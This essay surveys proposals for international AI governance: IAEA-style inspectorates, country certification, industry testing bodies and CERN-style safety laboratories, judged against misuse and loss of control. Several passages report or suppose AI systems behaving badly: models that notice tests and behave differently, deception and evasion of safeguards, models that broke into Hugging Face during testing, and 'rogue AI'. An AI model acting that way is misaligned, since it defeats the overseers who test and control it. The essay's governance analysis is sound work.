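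This answer is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. No government wants a stranger to build a pathogen with a chatbot's help, and a trial can show whether that is possible. Whether a model would resist its operators is much harder to observe, particularly since models have become better at noticing tests, as Bengio and colleagues found. Agreeing that AI matters for national security can also give governments a reason to race.

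Critics can also object that the IAEA has never had compulsory access to the most prized programmes of the strongest states. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five recognized nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the United States and China, where the leading developers are. Arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow, which allowed each side to inspect the other, are a closer precedent.

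Belfield accepts that a finished AI model is intangible but argues that the process of making one is not. If trends continue, a frontier training run in 2030 would take 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, tens of millions of advanced chips and about 5 gigawatts of power. Many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. An inspector could therefore monitor a training run much as the IAEA monitors an enrichment plant.

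Anthropic gave the critics a good reply in June 2026, in a post on what a pause in AI development would require. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* quotes the company's view that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", that their inputs have general uses, and that whoever quietly continues could inherit the lead. A huge data centre is easy to find, but nobody can see from the outside whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. SiliconANGLE (2026) made a similar comparison with aircraft and enrichment plants, which inspectors can physically examine.

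In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy called verifying a comprehensive ban "practically impossible", because the most advanced projects may be secret and the technology has many users, often serves both military and civilian purposes, and can be built into many other systems.

Kozyulin's remarks about users and embedded systems concern finished models, and there the critics are right, because visiting a data centre won't reveal what a fraudster does with a copied model. But a developer has to prevent loss of control where it trains and tests a new system, and inspectors can in principle go there. Belfield's defence is therefore strongest when the concern is loss of control, although the plan starts from misuse. The defence also assumes, as Belfield acknowledges, that large concentrations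 of chips will remain important. If better algorithms or training spread over many sites made them less important, the case for all four institutions would be much weaker. The recent gains that Bengio and colleagues describe from techniques applied after initial training already weaken it somewhat.

Belfield disputes the claim that the IAEA has failed, saying that most assessments find the agency remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. Belfield also notes that 178 of the 193 UN member states belong to it.

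Membership is a poor measure of how the IAEA handles hard cases, which are the critics' best evidence. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq ran a secret programme to make weapons material while inspectors checked what it had declared. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI inspectorate could likewise miss an undeclared data centre or lose a member government. In the IAEA's favour, it gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites after Iraq, and nine states have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five might have them within about a decade. It is hard to say how much inspection contributed to that restraint.

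Time may be a more serious problem than any of these. Belfield says the nuclear regime took decades to build and expects AI institutions to take years or decades. The plan opens with tests of GPT-5 and models released around the same time. OpenAI has since moved on to a newer model, Astra, and no international agency has begun inspections.

### From inspectors to agreed limits

OpenAI returned to the idea in 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported on 13 May, hours before President Trump met President Xi, that the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, suggested that it could resemble the IAEA and grow out of links between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and safety institutes elsewhere, which is close to Belfield's route. In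 Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), Lehane describes the IAEA as setting safety standards to prevent the spread of weapons, but the agency keeps safety standards and weapons prevention separate. The same article reports that White House officials had previously indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) put misuse first. It treated frontier safety as a matter of national security and named cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It wanted the American centre to test the most capable models. It mentioned international bodies that would coordinate on risks, safeguards and security incidents only as a more ambitious idea for the future.

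Five days later Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) for an international organization to help coordinate the leading AI projects and reduce catastrophic risk. One goal was to let the world slow frontier development when necessary, so that safety and alignment research and society's defences could keep up. The proposed organization has no inspectors. It is less like the IAEA than like another suggestion in the 2023 post, that the leading projects agree on a maximum yearly growth in AI capability. In July, after talks at the G7 summit in France, Altman argued for an American-led forum on standards and risk analysis. SiliconANGLE contrasted this with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's earlier call for stricter rules in the style of the US aviation regulator.

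By September, loss of control had become the leading concern in OpenAI's proposals. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities, preserving human control, and deciding when development should slow or stop. The essay also called for developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, and for independent verification under American law. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* followed on 21 September, proposing common measurements and shared protocols for reporting incidents. OpenAI was therefore asking international bodies to set standards and national bodies to carry out verification.

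People outside the industry continued to use the older comparison with nuclear weapons. In Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026), a contender to succeed Guterres asked for rules like those on nuclear arms, which suggests control of a dangerous technology rather than a research programme. A day later, in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued that the world had governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü once headed the organization that inspects chemical weapons sites. They put existential risk first, as OpenAI's founders did in 2023, and the term again covers both threats.

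On 30 November the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proposal for limits on AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Brockman, argues for restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people so that humans stay in control. It warns that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

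The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

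exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score is better.

Perplexity gives regulators a single number for general ability, which a compute threshold only approximates. But techniques applied after initial training can make a model far more useful without lowering its perplexity, and perplexity doesn't measure whether the model obeys its operators or will help someone build a weapon. Altman and Brockman would instead base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that they don't specify the level of that limit, who would check compliance, or a penalty for breaking it. The company's standard is clearer than the vague ones its founders proposed three and a half years earlier,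 in 2023, but it has dropped the inspector, although the founders had been fairly clear about inspection.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the threat of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards, while the threat of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei proposes that American law require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside companies with the same access as employees. The law would also limit the speed of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance, and the pace of frontier AI development as a whole.

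Amodei's evaluators are the closest equivalent to inspectors in either proposal. They would see much more than an inspector who counts chips, and this wider access matters most for loss-of-control risks. However, they would work under national law. On the international side, Amodei refers back to a plan from earlier in the autumn, in which the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

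Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights against theft and improve alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on stronger ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At that pace, an international agency that needed years to agree on a standard would be of little use, which may partly explain Amodei's preference for national law.

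Inspectors can only confirm that a developer follows known good practice, so every inspectorate in this family depends on that practice being enough to keep a superintelligence under control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes that it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but finds even Anthropic's best standards "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. If he is right, even a perfect inspection report offers no protection, and the useful power is the power to stop development.

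According to Dawn, Anthropic wrote in a June post that an agreement to stop would require several well-resourced frontier developers to join, along with rules on what triggers a pause and what lifts it. Anthropic also asked who would adjudicate. OpenAI's founders had proposed an international authority with the right to inspect in 2023, but neither company's November proposal specifies an adjudicator.

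## Bodies that set standards and certify countries or companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would practise jurisdictional certification, judging governments' regulation instead of individual companies. The paper has twelve authors, including Ho, whose four-body scheme had appeared the month before; Reuel, who had called for an international agency in April; and two Microsoft employees. The IAIO resembles the Governance Organization in Ho's scheme, but Ho and colleagues left open whether that body would monitor states or companies, while the IAIO would monitor states and only rarely companies.

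In 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic turned to a different kind of body, one that tests the companies' models directly and is American, at least at first.

### How a country would earn a certificate

The IAIO would first agree on minimum standards with national regulators, companies and academics. Trager and colleagues focus on frontier systems that could threaten public safety. They expect states to agree more easily on these than on a subject like privacy. Any country could set stricter rules for itself.

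In one proposed version of the standards, every certified country would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need the first for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP. Before training, the developer would describe its methods, data and hardware to the regulator, and either the developer or a third party would assess the risks. The regulator would also control access to the finished model and require protection against copying. The second licence would be for companies that train large models, and would depend on their security and past compliance. The third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Their operators could not supply computing power to unlicensed developers, and would have to report customers who were training frontier models.

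The figures are only examples, but under them a developer could break the rules in a small data centre whose operator has no duty to notice. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, 1,000 chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than 12 days. A data centre with 500 chips, too small to need a licence, would take about 23 days.

Once the standards existed, the IAIO would audit each country to check whether its laws contain them and whether its regulator can enforce them. The FATF already does something similar for money laundering, and its reviewers assess eleven outcomes as well as the text of the law.

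The IAIO could not punish anyone itself. Certified countries would do that through their own trade laws, by refusing goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries, as in Belfield's later plan. Aviation authorities already enforce ICAO standards in much the same way.

In a stricter version, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Most treaties are hard to enforce because punishing a violator hurts a government politically, so each government hopes another will do it. Under the stricter version, violators would be punished by default, and governments would have to act together to prevent it. Trager and colleagues admit that this version takes more political will at the start, and that if one large market left, others could follow in a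 chain.

They also argue that trade law permits such restrictions, because its safety and security exceptions cover measures that are not disguised protectionism.

### A developer in an uncertified country

Suppose a company in an uncertified country trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its government requires no licence, so nobody outside the company has reviewed the plans or tested the model. The company sells the model to hospitals abroad and to a carmaker in a certified country, and the carmaker uses it to design parts.

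When the trade rules take effect, hospitals in certified countries can no longer buy the model. The carmaker also has to stop using it, because the rules cover AI anywhere in the supply chain. Otherwise, other certified countries will refuse its cars. Chip suppliers in certified countries stop their deliveries.

All of this puts pressure on the company's government without requiring the IAIO to visit the company. The government can pass a licensing law and build a regulator. If it can't afford a regulator, it can ask the IAIO to monitor the company while still imposing any penalties itself. After a successful audit, the government receives its certificate and trade resumes.

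The pressure works only if the company wants foreign customers or more chips. It would have little effect on a company that served its home market with chips it already owned, and a company that gave its model away online would have no sales to lose. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which AI had helped design a car part. Trager and colleagues mention techniques for marking digital goods and proving that nobody has tampered with them, but a metal part may carry no trace of the software used to design it.

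### Why the national regulator inspects

In this scheme, the developer's own government inspects the company, mainly to protect secrets. An inspector who knows enough to judge a frontier system also knows a good deal about how to build one, and Trager and colleagues note that states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets. In their design, the national agency acts as a "firewall" between the company and the international body.

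Setting standards would still require some sensitive information. Whoever sets a compute threshold, for example, has to know how efficient the best algorithms are. If a company found a tenfold improvement, reporting it to the IAIO might reveal it to competitors. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving the technical reasons, much as governments share intelligence with the IAEA without naming their sources. They concede that other countries would find such advice less convincing.

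The larger drawback of the firewall is that the IAIO has to rely on the government that gains most from its companies' success. Auditors can check whether a regulator has adequate laws and staff, but would find it much harder to tell whether it knowingly approved a dangerous model. The scheme therefore deals better with weak regulators than with dishonest ones, although Ho and colleagues were worried about dishonest governments when they argued for monitoring. Leading states could inspect foreign companies themselves or make IAIO inspection a condition of trade, but Trager and colleagues expect that to be controversial.

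The proposal for an International AI Organization (IAIO) cites aviation and finance as evidence that certification works. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither figure isolates the effect of the institution. Aircraft improved greatly over those 75 years, and a country can comply with the FATF's rules while criminals still launder money there. The figures do show that many governments will change their laws to meet an outside standard, which is most of what the IAIO would ask of them.

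### Military AI and the threat this suits

The scheme covers only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as everything except systems built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They limit it this way because private companies lead the field, civilian regulation looks feasible now, and arms control is slow and often fails. They accept that military competition may push states to take greater risks than commercial competition does, and hope that experience with civilian rules will make later military agreements easier.

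Private companies still lead the field in 2026, so the first reason still holds. But the exemption is wide. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) excludes defence and national security from its survey, partly because many countries exempt them from their AI laws and often govern them through unpublished rules. An IAIO auditor could certify a country without learning anything about its military projects. A government could also make a frontier project exempt by taking direct charge of it, and an allied partnership like Belfield's might be exempt for the same reason.

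Trager and colleagues cite both accidents and misuse as risks, and argue that the regime would stop states from using lax rules to attract companies. The regime seems best suited to regulating careless commercial developers in countries with weak regulation, whether the danger is a model that nobody can control or one that helps a customer make a weapon. It does much less about a government that misuses AI itself, or a criminal who downloads a model from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues want regulation to begin before training, partly because a finished model is easy to copy.

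### The testing bodies proposed in 2026

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a plan for an American standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA regulates brokers in the United States. It is a nonprofit funded by the companies it regulates and supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*).

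Industry would provide most of the money for the body Hassabis proposes, which would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would decide which models count as frontier by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. These scores would reflect performance gains that a compute threshold misses, but nobody knows a model's scores until the company has trained it.

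The tests would cover dangerous capabilities, such as skill in cyberattacks and biology, and some aspects of controllability. Hassabis wants tests for deception and for attempts to get around safeguards, and wants models to write out their reasoning in a form people can read. The companies would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret so developers could not train their models to pass them.

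At first, companies would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could deploy a model in the United States only if it passed. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. The rules could apply to models from any country, so the scheme, like the IAIO, is a form of certification through market access. Unlike under the IAIO, a foreign company could qualify by passing the test, however poor the regulation in its home country.

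Amodei had proposed a stricter scheme in June, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ground unsafe aircraft. Frontier models would undergo compulsory testing and auditing, and the release of a model that fell short would be "blocked or reversed". According to a summary from Fudan University, the testing would apply to models above a compute threshold, and the government could block a release. The summary lists cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control among the risks that concerned Amodei.

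In early June, ARY News' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported that Altman would ask Congress for more money for the Commerce Department's existing testing programme and oppose any requirement for permission before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's blueprint for federal law with Anthropic's approach, noting that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not stop a deployment. The tests would cover more than misuse. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI wanted the Commerce Department's centre to treat recursive self-improvement as an urgent priority and keep policymakers informed of progress towards it.

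The forum that Altman proposed in July would add an international layer. It would make AI available to the countries and companies that take part and follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would thus reward compliance with access to American technology, whereas the IAIO relies mainly on access to customers. At the end of July, after the Hugging Face breach, Altman went further and supported legislation to slow AI development, Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reports.

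In mid-September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that grew out of Hassabis's idea (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). It is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the companies first wanted federal oversight but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They hoped to launch by early 2027. The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies would presumably fund it, since it has no government backing.

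| Proposal | What it examines | Who can block a release | American or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Each country's regulation of frontier AI | The national regulator, by refusing a licence | International |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Cyber and biological risks, loss of control | The US government | American |
| OpenAI, June and July 2026 | National security risks, progress towards self-improving AI | Nobody, since release needs no approval | American testing, with an international forum led by the United States |
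| Hassabis, July 2026 | Dangerous capabilities, deception, evasion of safeguards | Nobody at first; later, failing the tests would close the US market | American, as a basis for international standards |
| Standards Authority, September 2026 | Models before release, incident reports, auditors | Powers not yet set out | Private, founded by three American companies |

Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, finds that the three company heads agree on independent testing before release and on American leadership. All three also point to near-term dangers, from cyberattacks to biological weapons, but they disagree about how much power the government should have.

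### When the regulated write the rules

The case for a private standards body rests on expertise and speed. Trager and colleagues, who wanted an international organisation, observed in 2023 that most of the expertise needed to write AI standards was in a few private organisations, and that private bodies usually act faster than intergovernmental ones but have less legitimacy. They cite ICANN, the private nonprofit that administers the internet's domain names, as effective despite constant complaints about its lack of oversight. Hassabis expects to revise the tests about every three months, which a treaty organisation would have difficulty doing.

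A shared standard also helps a company that wants to be careful but fears falling behind its rivals. If the leading American developers are only a few months apart, as Amodei said, a 30-day review could use up a third of a three-month lead. A company would hesitate to accept that delay alone, but it would not fall behind if every competitor faced the same one.

The obvious objection is that companies would be setting their own rules. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. The advocacy group ARI proposed in August that a federal regulator should set the standards, drawing on industry practice, government analysis and independent research, and should never lower them. A body run by the companies has no such restriction and could relax a test that its founders found inconvenient. Outsiders might not notice,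 because they have no reliable way to judge the accuracy of developers' safety claims, as Brundage (2026) argues in a paper on auditing.

Hassabis had partial answers to this, including federal oversight, independent board members and secret tests. The September plan drops federal oversight, the most important of these. FINRA is therefore a poor precedent for the Standards Authority as reported, because a government agency supervises FINRA and can correct it. Brookings analysts, quoted by SiliconANGLE, said the G7 should accept the companies' help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. Otherwise, a company that failed a test could leave.

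According to Fortune (2026), the investor David Sacks, a critic of regulation, called Amodei's regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Sacks expects models to wait in line for approval while China adopts no such limits. This objection is strongest against the FAA model, where a slow regulator could hold up every release, and weaker against a 30-day review. A rule covering every model sold in the United States would bind Chinese companies in that market but not at home, so the worry about China remains for any purely American scheme.

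### Standards for controllability

Companies may know their models better than anyone else and still not know how to write a standard for controlling them. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) finds significant ambiguity about what to standardise for advanced systems, when, and who should do it. This ambiguity matters more for controllability than for misuse, because trials can measure misuse but models may recognise tests of controllability.

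Testing before release also works better against misuse than against loss of control. Strangers can't use a model through an ordinary account until the company releases it, so a check before release comes early enough to address misuse. Loss of control can begin inside the company. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own testing, so a review that began 30 days before release could have come too late. The licences that Trager and colleagues describe start before training, which suits this threat better. Amodei moved in the same direction in September when he proposed tying each rise in capability to evaluations, audits and tests of a model's internal workings, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New* (2026).

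Some useful standards don't require knowing how to prove that a model will stay under control. A company can isolate its test environments, keep records of what its agents do and report incidents promptly. Incident reporting, which the Standards Authority plans to cover, would also supply evidence for better tests. A body that certified AI developers today could confirm that they had taken certain precautions, but it would have little basis for deciding how many are enough. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can draw on decades of crash investigations when they decide whether an aircraft is safe.

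## Joint safety research modelled on CERN

Inspecting developers against a standard depends on research into how to keep advanced systems under control. OpenAI's founders left that research to the companies, and Belfield left it to national safety institutes. Other authors want many countries to fund it jointly in a shared laboratory, which they usually compare to CERN.

The comparison with CERN is based on cost, since few countries can afford to train the largest AI models alone. According to Chatham House, CERN has concentrated on fundamental science instead of technical standards, so a laboratory that copied it closely would leave rules and inspection to other institutions.

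### Three meanings of "CERN for AI"

*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) credits the phrase "CERN for AI" to Gary Marcus, who later helped to propose an international agency. Marcus wanted a collaboration as large as CERN that would fund ambitious basic research and share the results worldwide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four projects that could carry the name: supplying computing power for any large AI project, training frontier models safely, applying AI to public goods such as clean energy, and studying how to understand and control AI systems.

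People now mostly use the CERN name for three kinds of project. A laboratory that does only safety research mainly addresses loss of control, though it also helps against misuse if its researchers study how to make models harder to abuse. A laboratory that also builds frontier systems can have several purposes, including defence against hostile AI and independence from American and Chinese companies. A European project for industrial competitiveness addresses neither risk, because its sponsors are worried about economic decline and reliance on foreign technology.

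The difference between the first two matters for safety because a laboratory that trains frontier models becomes one more developer that could lose control of a system or have one stolen.

### The AI Safety Project

The fourth body that Ho and colleagues proposed is the clearest example of a laboratory for safety research alone. It would have extensive computing power, its own engineers, and access to advanced models under agreements with the leading developers. It would recruit leading experts to work on making systems reliable and harder to misuse.

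The research would cover how to measure a model's reliability and dangerous capabilities, how to train models to be more reliable and to have dangerous capabilities that are weaker or easier to manage, and how to run finished systems safely, including security, monitoring and accident response. Most of this work, including the monitoring, would help against both misuse and safety failures.

Ho and colleagues argue that safety research is a public good. Every developer benefits from a discovery, whoever pays for it, so each has a reason to spend too little, which joint funding corrects. They also expect the Project's reputation and equipment to attract scientists who would otherwise work on something else. The Project wouldn't have to be a purely intergovernmental body like CERN or ITER, the international fusion reactor project, since companies and civil society groups employ many of the experts.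 Because countries see AI risks differently, Ho and colleagues expect the most concerned parties to start the Project, such as the American and British governments and some AI companies. Membership would broaden later so that developers everywhere use the results.

The design gives the Project no power to inspect a developer, demand a model or stop a release. Its researchers could report a dangerous flaw, but a regulator would have to act on the report. This lack of power should make the Project easier to create than an inspectorate, since members would give up little except money. But the Project would depend on the companies' goodwill for researchers and models, the two things it needs most.

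### Borrowing researchers and models from companies

Many of the people best qualified to work at the Project already do safety research at frontier companies. Ho and colleagues worry about drawing them away, because safety researchers may do better work when they can see how developers build a system, and because the companies need safety researchers on staff. They propose dual posts or advisory roles, and add that the problem could shrink if safety practice became a profession separate from research and development. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) also recommends dual posts, and warns that companies might do less safety research of their own once a joint project exists.

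A dual post makes a researcher less independent, because someone partly on a company's payroll has a reason to be gentle about its models, and the company can end the arrangement. Scott (2026) reports in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-author of the four-body paper, has written an open letter asking workers at frontier companies to consider quitting. Such departures would give a public laboratory more people to hire, but if safety researchers left, the companies would have fewer people who might notice a problem early.

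The other difficulty is giving visiting researchers access to models. They could copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, or learn enough about its design and training to rebuild it. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to refuse access, and a leak could also give a dangerous system to people who would misuse it.

Ho and colleagues suggest limiting membership, dividing information among teams, and reviewing work internally so that other scientists can still check the results. They would also give researchers only the access their work requires. Researchers can test a model for dangerous behaviour, or deliberately attack it to find weaknesses, just by sending it prompts and reading the answers. Mechanistic interpretability, or working out what a model's internal parts do, requires the weights and the architecture, but researchers may be able to do it on older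 models, which contain fewer valuable secrets.

These tiers suit research on misuse better than research on loss of control. A model's answers can show whether it will help someone make a pathogen, but they may not reveal a tendency to resist its operators, so researchers have to study its internal workings. An older model is a poor substitute if it never had that tendency. For example, researchers can learn little from a model that can't tell a test from real use about newer ones that behave differently when they notice a test. Research on loss of control therefore has the greatest need for full access to the latest models, and companies have the most reason to refuse it that access.

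Amodei's evaluators would work inside companies, so no one would need to move the weights. But each would check one company's work, whereas a joint laboratory could compare models from several. Ho and colleagues conclude that it is not yet clear whether the Project would be the most effective way to make technical progress on safety.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

Two months after the four-body paper, Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) proposed a network of laboratories that would build advanced AI as well as study it. The proposal responds to the threat of "rogue AI", Bengio's term for a powerful system that pursues harmful goals, whether a malicious person gave it those goals or it developed them against its operators' wishes.

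Regulation would make a rogue AI less likely, but Bengio doubts that it could reliably prevent one, because some countries will have weak rules, companies and armies may cut corners, and terrorists will ignore the law. Bengio therefore wants a "Plan B", in which well-governed laboratories build defensive AI at least as capable as the systems it may have to fight. Such AI might be needed, for example, against an attack by millions of coordinated computer viruses, which human defenders could not handle alone.

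Bengio proposes independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, with governments paying most of the cost. A multilateral umbrella body would coordinate them, set their rules and safety standards, and perhaps pool computing power and some of the money. It would also work with a globally representative body that sets safety protocols for all countries, including undemocratic ones. Bengio suggests a link with the United Nations, partly to stop a few rich countries from holding all the power. Both bodies would set standards, but the proposal includes no inspector for developers outside the network.

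Bengio wants to limit the influence of companies and governments on the laboratories. A company would want to sell what it builds, and the safest designs may sell badly. For example, an AI that cannot act on its own is safer than one that can, but it has fewer commercial uses. A government might use the technology against rival states or its political opponents. The member countries would therefore negotiate the funding together and forbid the laboratories from pursuing military or economic dominance.

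He prefers several laboratories to one because different teams try different ideas, and because a single laboratory could fall under the control of one government or company. If one laboratory created a rogue AI, that AI would face several friendly systems of about equal strength.

One weakness of that last argument is that adding laboratories makes it more likely that at least one will fail. If each laboratory had a 1% chance per year of losing control of a system, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one failure among ten laboratories would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6% per year. The network would rely on the other laboratories to contain each failure. Friendly systems might stop a cyberattack, but they could do less about a pathogen that someone had already released. The risks would also not be independent, because laboratories that share their methods could share a flaw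 that makes several systems fail in the same way.

Bengio could reply that many developers already exist, so the world will face these risks with or without the network. The proposal would at least give some of the strongest systems to organisations whose only task is defence. His later essay, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), lists concentration of power as a third kind of catastrophic risk, alongside destruction by weak actors and loss of control. This concern helps explain why he proposes a network rather than a single site, since someone concerned only with theft or escape might prefer one heavily guarded site.

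### A European blueprint

The original idea of a safety laboratory had no budget or constitution. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is the most detailed attempt to supply both. It describes an institution that would do safety research and also train frontier models.

The Centre estimates that the institution would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The European Union, member countries and private partners would provide most of the initial funding, and the institution would later earn money from licences and spare computing capacity. Spending would have to continue on this scale because AI chips last about four years on average. Each of the Union's existing AI Factories, which give researchers and small firms computing power, could spend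 at most €400 million on computing hardware. That would buy about 5,000 leading chips, while private companies were building clusters of more than 100,000.

The founding members would be countries of the European Union and European Economic Area, plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and have access only to less sensitive research and to products that run on the institution's own servers. A member that passed on technology without permission could lose its vote, its access or, ultimately, its membership.

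Politicians would control the largest decisions. Each country would nominate one representative to a Member Representative Board, which would appoint the executive director and approve major decisions to scale up or release models. Votes would partly reflect how much each country had invested, and important decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The European Commission might have a seat to break ties. Petropoulos and colleagues chose politicians over scientists because they expected politics to influence the institution either way and wanted that influence to be visible.

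The institution would have two advisory boards of independent experts. The Mission Alignment Board would audit the institution's main strategic choices and publish some of the results. The Scaling and Deployment Board would help write a safety framework and check that staff followed it. If a model crossed a danger threshold in synthetic biology, for instance, the framework could require closer monitoring and stronger protection against theft. Management would run everything else, so that member governments could not steer grants towards their own industries.

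The legal form would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private body under European Union law. An intergovernmental treaty like CERN's could take years to conclude, while EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for supercomputers, began work ten months after it was proposed. EuroHPC also had trouble recruiting, which the paper attributes partly to hiring limits EuroHPC imposed on itself.

The institution would reserve at least 25% of its computing power and staff spending for foundational research on interpretability, systems with mathematically guaranteed limits, and more reliable reasoning. That share of the whole budget would be roughly €8 billion over three years. The rest would go to building large models, applying them and developing hardware. One hardware project would create tamper-resistant features that help verify how people use AI chips, the sort of tool Belfield's inspectors would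 need.

The institution would set standards only for itself, though the hope is that other developers would copy its safety framework. It could audit and discipline its own members, but would have no authority over the companies that lead the field. The plan protects against misuse mainly through security and careful release, and against loss of control mainly through the foundational programmes. Yet it treats Europe's economy and security as reasons for the institution that are as important as trustworthy AI. If money ran short, projects that could earn a return would compete with safety research, and the 25% floor would be the main protection for that research.

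### Laboratories built for independence

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) moved the case for a shared frontier laboratory further from safety. It addresses "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and resources but too little of either to build frontier models alone. Bengio is among its 29 authors.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries that buy American or Chinese AI may face data theft, sudden loss of service or worse terms of trade, while those that avoid it may fall behind in industry, science and defence. Bridge powers could pool computing power, people and data to build models that no foreign supplier could switch off. Abecassis and colleagues treat responsible development partly as a way to attract researchers. They also want the partnership to work on trustworthiness because high-stakes industries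 need reliable systems.

Like Bengio's network, the partnership would spread work over several sites and share costs, but its purpose is markedly different. The network's laboratories would have had defence against rogue AI as their only mission, while the partnership is meant to strengthen its members' economies and armed forces. The 2023 ban on seeking dominance does not strictly rule that out, but it does show how easily a coalition that leaves out the United States and China could look like another competitor.

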